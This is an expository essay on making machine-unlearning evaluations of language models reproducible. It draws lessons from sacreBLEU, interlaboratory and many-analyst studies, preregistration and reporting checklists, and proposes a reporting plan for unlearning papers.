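Testing every method under every harness would measure the problem, but it wouldn't stop new papers from adding to it. Researchers in machine translation, medicine, psychology and brain imaging have had similar trouble with results that depend on who computes them, and they have tried several remedies. Some of these remedies have been followed up with figures on what changed afterwards, though the figures seldom show that the remedy caused the change.

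### A standard scorer that prints its settings

Machine translation is the closest precedent. Researchers there have long compared systems mainly by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

Here p_n is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. The formula does not define what counts as a word, so someone still has to decide. Treating "rich-text" as two words instead of one changes all four shares.

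In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how BLEU scores change when text is split into words in different ways. He scored one system's translations in 12 language directions, varying how both the translations and the references were split.

| How the text was split into words | German to English | English to Russian | English to Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common tokenizer | 31.2 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
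| The same, with compounds split | 31.7 | 33.3 | 18.7 |
| The official competition script | 33.0 | 32.0 | 19.9 |

Across the 12 directions, the gap between the highest and lowest score for the same translations ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 points and averaged about 1.0, which is more than the improvements many papers report. No fixed correction would remove this gap, because switching from the common tokenizer to the official script raises the score by 1.8 points for German to English but lowers it by 1.3 for English to Russian. Post also tried to work out which procedure seven influential papers had used, but couldn't tell for certain for four of them.

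Post's solution was sacreBLEU, a program that takes translations as ordinary text, downloads the references and splits the text into tokens itself. With each score it prints a short string, called a signature, that records the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capital letters, the splitting rule and the program's version. Post modelled this on research in parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where a shared scoring program had kept results comparable for almost thirty years.

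Researchers were slow to adopt sacreBLEU at first. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, checked 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020 and found that sacreBLEU was gaining users but was still far from widely adopted in 2020. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work, and some of these didn't use sacreBLEU. Such comparisons are risky because ordinary differences in processing can change a score, and in one case Marie and colleagues tested, they moved it from 25.5 to 27.8. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls sacreBLEU the "gold standard" for published scores. This suggests that it has caught on, but a remark in one paper's background section is weak evidence of how many researchers use it.

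A signature for unlearning would have to cover more, because sacreBLEU only marks finished text, whereas a language-model harness also writes the prompt. For TOFU it would need at least these fields:

- the benchmark version, the forget set and the wording of the questions
- the prompt template, the chat template and the number of start tokens
- the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the maximum answer length
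- the scorer, its version and the formula for the aggregate score
- the rule for answers that the scorer can't use

OpenUnlearning and OLMES already fix many of these settings in their configurations. Printing the settings as a signature in the results table would help readers judge whether two numbers are comparable.

### When the standard is wrong

When a default is wrong for a particular use, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, the written labels researchers use for individual signs. One translation scores 25.61 with sacreBLEU's default settings, but 10.18 with the internal splitting turned off, as the paper recommends for glosses. The default separates the asterisk from labels such as "GERN1*" and then counts the asterisks as matching words. The signature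 would help a reader find this mistake but wouldn't prevent it.

Habit can also keep a weak measure in use. Of the papers that Marie and colleagues surveyed, 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% relied on it alone. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better, but 89% of those never appeared in another translation paper at the conferences surveyed. Relying on BLEU alone can lead to wrong conclusions. In a 2020 competition for Japanese to English, one system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, but human judges preferred the other system, which also scored higher on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters. If unlearning researchers all adopted one harness with ROUGE-L, their scores would be comparable, but "She writes in French" would still score like a correct answer.

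The objection is a good reason to publish raw outputs along with the harness version, so that anyone can rescore the old answers when someone finds an error in the scorer. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared their results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, the two sets of runs had used different test examples because the order of rows in the data had changed. On another, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers, which had received zero points, while the reruns produced text and scored slightly above zero. Neither fault would have been visible in an average. Raw outputs let others change the scorer, but trying a different prompt requires the checkpoint.

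Developers can also fit their methods to a fixed harness without meaning to. ECO's classifier, for example, learned to rely on a single word in the prompt template. Hidden tests are the usual defense. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program in which the US standards agency NIST tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. An unlearning benchmark could publish one prompt template for development and hold back several others for the final test. Someone would have to run the test server, and the hidden templates would slowly become less useful, because developers would learn a little about what works from each score they got back.

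### The same checkpoint in several laboratories

Laboratories that measure, say, the lead in drinking water check one another by testing identical samples. Measurement scientists distinguish two kinds of spread in the results. Repeatability is the spread when one laboratory measures the same sample again with the same equipment, and reproducibility is the spread when different laboratories measure it. In the usual model, a result is

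y = m + L + e,

where m is the overall average, L is the laboratory's own deviation and e is the error of one run. The two variances are then related by

reproducibility variance = var(L) + repeatability variance.

For a single checkpoint, L corresponds to a(h) + d(m, h), the harness terms in the earlier score formula, and e corresponds to the run-to-run noise ε.

Suppose five groups each test the same unlearned checkpoint twice with their own harness. Their average accuracies are 27%, 29%, 31%, 36% and 27%, and repeated runs within a group have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The five averages have a variance of 14. Run-to-run noise contributes 0.5 of that, because each average comes from two runs, so the between-group variance, var(L), is about 13.5. Adding the single-run variance of 1 gives a reproducibility variance of about 14.5. Two results differ by less than 1.96 · √2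 standard deviations 95% of the time, which is 2.8 points for two runs by the same group and 10.6 points for runs by different groups. Error bars from one group's reruns would therefore make scores copied between papers look almost four times as precise as they are.

Groups can get different results even when they follow the same protocol. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception*, several teams followed one registered plan to repeat a 2015 experiment on how rhythmic sound affects hearing. The teams with the strongest and weakest effects differed so much that, working alone, they could have reached opposite conclusions. The paper suggests differences in audio equipment and experimenters as possible reasons. Chance is another possible reason, because the reported test implies that these two teams had only 13 participants in total, and they were singled out for having the most extreme results.

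Checkpoints suit this kind of study better than people or water samples because every group can have an exact copy. Published scores for Zephyr-7B agree well before unlearning but poorly after RMU, so a study that circulated only intact models would miss the problem. A better set would be a target model, a retain model and one unlearned model that often ignores the answer format. If five groups each ran every model twice, the study would need 30 evaluations, and no training if the organizers used released checkpoints. Most of the effort would go into getting five groups to take part.

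### Many analysts and many analyses

A many-analyst study gives every team the same data and question but lets each choose its own analysis, whereas an interlaboratory study can give every group the same instructions. The best-known example of a many-analyst study is the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study of 2020. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams received brain scans of 108 people who had performed a task involving risky decisions. Each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was active.

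*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question. It was 84% for one question, about 6% for several others, and between roughly a fifth and a little over a third for five. When 33% of teams say yes, two teams picked at random disagree about 45% of the time, compared with 11% when 6% say yes. A single summary of how much analysts disagree would therefore hide that the teams agreed well on some questions and poorly on others.

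According to the commentary, the yes-or-no format also adds to the disagreement. Two teams with almost the same brain map can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and reach opposite conclusions. The question "Has the model forgotten?" has the same weakness. A many-analyst study of unlearning should collect scores and answers as well as each team's verdict.

In social science, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* found that researchers disagreed even on the direction of the effect. Among the estimates from 71 teams, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Of 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs didn't explain the spread.

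A critic, Engzell, responded that researchers need to specify hypotheses carefully. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed, and added that they had meant to imitate a common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and some suitable data but don't look for the best possible test. Unlearning teams that take "forgotten" to mean "never says the fact", "matches the retain model" or "can't relearn the fact quickly" are also testing different hypotheses, so disagreement between their results would be weak evidence about the quality of their code.

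Disagreement isn't always so large. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compared 38 analyses of recordings that use light to track blood oxygen in the brain. On five of seven hypotheses about groups of people, at least 80% of the teams agreed. Teams tended to agree more where earlier literature strongly supported an answer, so their expectations may have contributed. However, *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* found that analysis choices could change the results even with simulated scans, which allow fewer choices than a real study.

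A single team can get some of the same information from a multiverse analysis, in which it lists the defensible options for each choice and runs every combination. A specification curve sorts the results by size and marks the options behind each one, so a reader can see whether, for example, all the favorable results come from the same scorer. Gringras planned a main curve with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers, and an exploratory curve that varied nine choices in 384 combinations.

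All 384 combinations use the same underlying answers, so they are far from 384 independent pieces of evidence. A researcher can also change the share of analyses that favor a method by adding near-duplicate options. With ten versions of ROUGE and one judge, for example, a method that looks good only under ROUGE succeeds in 91% of the analyses. Multiverse analysis also treats every included procedure as correct, which is often false for unlearning. A harness that compares answer letters after a prompt that asks for a full sentence is faulty, and including it as a reasonable option would only add noise. The list of options therefore needs as much justification as any single choice would.

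### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

Preregistration makes selective reporting much harder, because a dated public plan names the main analysis in advance. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good unlearning methods under four harnesses whose results are independent. The researcher's favorite has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of leading in at least one, and without a plan the researcher could more easily present that result as the whole experiment.

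In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones.

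The comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, because registration and publication date coincide perfectly. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin considered several explanations and thought registration fitted best, but explicitly made no causal claim.

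Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, between 48% and 56% of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. This comparison is more telling because it doesn't depend on differences between periods. It shows how much room there was for selection, though it can't prove that the earlier researchers used it.

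In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports from the same period. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Less selective publication and fewer false positives are plausible reasons for the difference. But researchers chose the format themselves, and those unsure of their result have more to gain from guaranteed publication, so the registered reports' hypotheses may have been less likely to be true from the start.

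Neither comparison shows that the lower share is the correct one. The 8% could be too low if the trials failed to detect some useful treatments. But both gaps are large and the mechanism is simple, so it probably explains at least some of the difference. The case for preregistration is at least as strong in unlearning as in medicine, because trying another scorer on saved answers takes minutes, whereas a trial's investigators can only analyze the outcomes they paid to measure.

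### Checklists that the software can fill in

Reporting checklists make omissions easier to notice. In 1996, medical journals introduced CONSORT, a checklist for trials. One of its best-known parts is a diagram showing how many patients entered a trial and how many dropped out at each stage. In the heart trials, the share of papers with such a diagram rose from 5 of 30 to 14 of 25, according to Kaplan and Irvin. The same doubts apply to the cause of this improvement, and 11 of the later papers still had no diagram.

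An unlearning paper could use the same diagram for answers. If Doshi and Stickland used all 1,273 biosecurity questions, their diagram for RMU would show 1,273 questions asked, roughly 475 usable answers, and roughly 186 correct answers. A reader could use these three numbers to calculate the accuracy under any of the rules for unusable answers and see why another paper had twice the score.

Checklists are also easy to fill in without changing anything. Carro, Burnell and colleagues warn in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, that factsheets written after the fact can cover up questionable practices and give a false sense of quality. Under their protocol, researchers write down the goals, design and plan in advance and record every later deviation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that forms take effort, duplicate work teams have done elsewhere,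 and have not caught on widely. The harness already has most of the information, so it could write the settings and answer counts to a file at the end of each run. Researchers would then only have to explain their choices.

### A reporting plan for one unlearning paper

Imagine a paper that proposes a new unlearning method and compares it with seven existing ones on TOFU's 10% forget set, using Llama-3.2-1B. Before the final runs, the team would post a dated plan that contains:

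- the main analysis, for instance the share of knowledge still showing, (U − R) / (T − R), with the chat template and a judge
- the largest acceptable loss of utility, and the smallest difference between methods that the team considers important
- the settings to try for each method, and the score that will select among them
- the treatment of unusable answers and failed judge calls

The final comparison then uses a small grid of eight methods, two templates (bare text and chat), two scorers (extraction strength and a judge) and three training seeds, for 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 evaluations. Each seed also has a target model and a retain model, and evaluating these six models with both templates and both scorers adds 6 × 4 = 24. With the paper, the team publishes the harness's exact code commit, every prompt as the model received it, the raw answers and the judge's replies.

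Tuning should use different material from the final test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the reported result. On TOFU, that would leave about 100 of the 400 forget questions for the reported result, and a leak rate of 20% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points instead of 2. A developer knows which facts it wants to remove, so a better compromise is to tune on the original wording and report results on paraphrases the team hasn't used before. Using a separate target model for tuning also keeps the final seeds untouched.

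The results below are invented to show how to read the grid. Each is the percentage of knowledge still showing, averaged over the three seeds.

| Template and scorer | New method | NPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare text, extraction strength | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Bare text, judge | 20 | 34 | −14 |
| Chat template, extraction strength | 15 | 28 | −13 |
| Chat template, judge | 41 | 33 | +8 |

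The new method leads in three of the four rows and by 9 points on average, so without a plan the team might have been tempted to headline the average. But the plan made the last row the main analysis, because users talk to the model through the chat template and care about what its answers mean. The team would therefore have to report that the new method didn't beat NPO on the main test, and that the result depends on the harness.

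Three seeds are too few to tell whether the 8-point gap in the last row is real. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. If the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the interval is ±12 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Ten seeds would narrow the interval to ±3.6 points. Three seeds are still enough to reveal a method that works on one target model and fails on the next, which a single seed can't do.

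### What the plan costs

The grid adds few unlearning runs, because most of them go to tuning. If the team tries 20 settings for each of the eight methods, tuning takes 160 runs. One final seed per method would bring the total to 168, and three would bring it to 184, an increase of about 10%. With three seeds, the team also has to fine-tune eight models: a target and a retain model for each seed, and another pair for tuning.

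Only the judge needs written answers. The 24 unlearned models and six reference models, each under two templates, produce 60 sets of 400 answers, or 24,000 in total. If each judge call takes 300 tokens, marking them all takes 7.2 million tokens, which would cost about $7 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Checking 200 of the marks by hand at 30 seconds each takes less than two hours. Most of the extra burden is therefore the time researchers spend writing the plan, explaining departures from it and cleaning up the files. Utility tests would require more answers but no more trained models.

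Researchers can't publish everything when the subject is dangerous. A team that removes biosecurity knowledge from a model, for example, can't responsibly release answers that leak some of it. The team could publish the question numbers and scores, and let trusted evaluators see the answers.

Safety tests that search for attacks take far more compute. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes per harmful request for GCG with its default settings. Running it on 100 requests for 24 models under two templates would take about 1.2 billion. Teams usually reduce this by testing on a subset they choose themselves, but Beyer and colleagues point out that this shifts the work to later researchers, who must rerun every earlier method on their own subset to compare fairly. A small subset fixed once by the benchmark's creators would save compute for everyone. A team could then run the full grid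 with prompts that need little compute and reserve GCG for the two or three leading methods.

### Worst-case claims need a search

Even with these practices, a good average does not guarantee that a system will never fail. Carro and colleagues note that safety evaluations often analyze extreme cases to find the specific conditions under which a system fails. If a grid of two templates shows no leak in any cell, a third way of asking may still bring the fact out.

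Running more random tests rules out rare leaks only slowly. If 300 independent attempts produce no leak, the leak rate per attempt is probably below 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test 22% of the time, and someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of getting at least one leak. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts would have an even higher chance.

A claim that a model won't reveal something needs a deliberate search for counterexamples. Researchers can register the search procedure in advance, including the attack methods, number of attempts, computing budget, judge and stopping rule, but not the prompts, since a good search adapts to what it finds. They should also run the same search against the retain model to see how many leaks could be lucky guesses.

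Registering such a search matters more when it finds nothing than when it finds a leak. A verified leak refutes the claim that the model never leaks, however the tester found it. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence if its budget was small, and readers also need to know that the team didn't run five searches and report only the one that found nothing.

### What AI evaluators had adopted by late 2026

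Shared formats for results have made the most visible progress. Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition launched in February 2026, stores each result with its source, model, settings and metric, and optionally with the model's answer to each question. It converts logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. By May it held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, according to Batzner and colleagues. When two sources report different scores for the same model and benchmark, the database keeps both, as it does for LLaMA-65B on MMLU.

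Hugging Face launched its own service, Community Evals, in the same month. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's page with a link to the full record. OpenEval proposes a similar repository organized by individual test questions.

The formats have mostly shown how little people report. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of the groups, the maximum answer length, the temperature or another basic setting was missing. Some of these gaps are harmless, since log-likelihood scoring uses neither a temperature nor an answer length. But where developers and outside evaluators reported on the same model and benchmark, the evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers filled in none.

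Independent checks are also rare. 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Among 181 groups of scores that came from several organizations, 94 contained a difference above the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues use. The threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so some of those differences may be chance.

Official guidance now recommends much of what other fields do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. In a separate study of 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that a family of statistical models often measured the uncertainty of scores more precisely than current techniques. The International Network's July guide recommends that evaluators number their versions, keep full logs and prompts, record the code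 commit, and check judges against human judgments. It also recommends worst-case statistics for risk assessment, but leaves adversarial testing to other documents.

To catch faulty setups, the guide recommends that evaluators compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. In unlearning evaluations, this check can miss errors because a broken prompt can produce the same low score expected of an unlearned model, so evaluators should also inspect the raw answers when the score agrees with the literature.

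Preregistration has barely begun, although the International Network's glossary calls it best practice and Gringras's study shows that a single researcher can do it. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark that Reuel and colleagues examined. Some plans may still exist, because few sources have anywhere to record one.

The new formats also don't yet require the details that matter most for unlearning. For tests that don't involve agents, Reuel and colleagues' minimum for reproducibility is the temperature and the maximum answer length. A WMDP record could meet that minimum without mentioning the start token or the rule for unusable answers, either of which can change a score by about 15 points.
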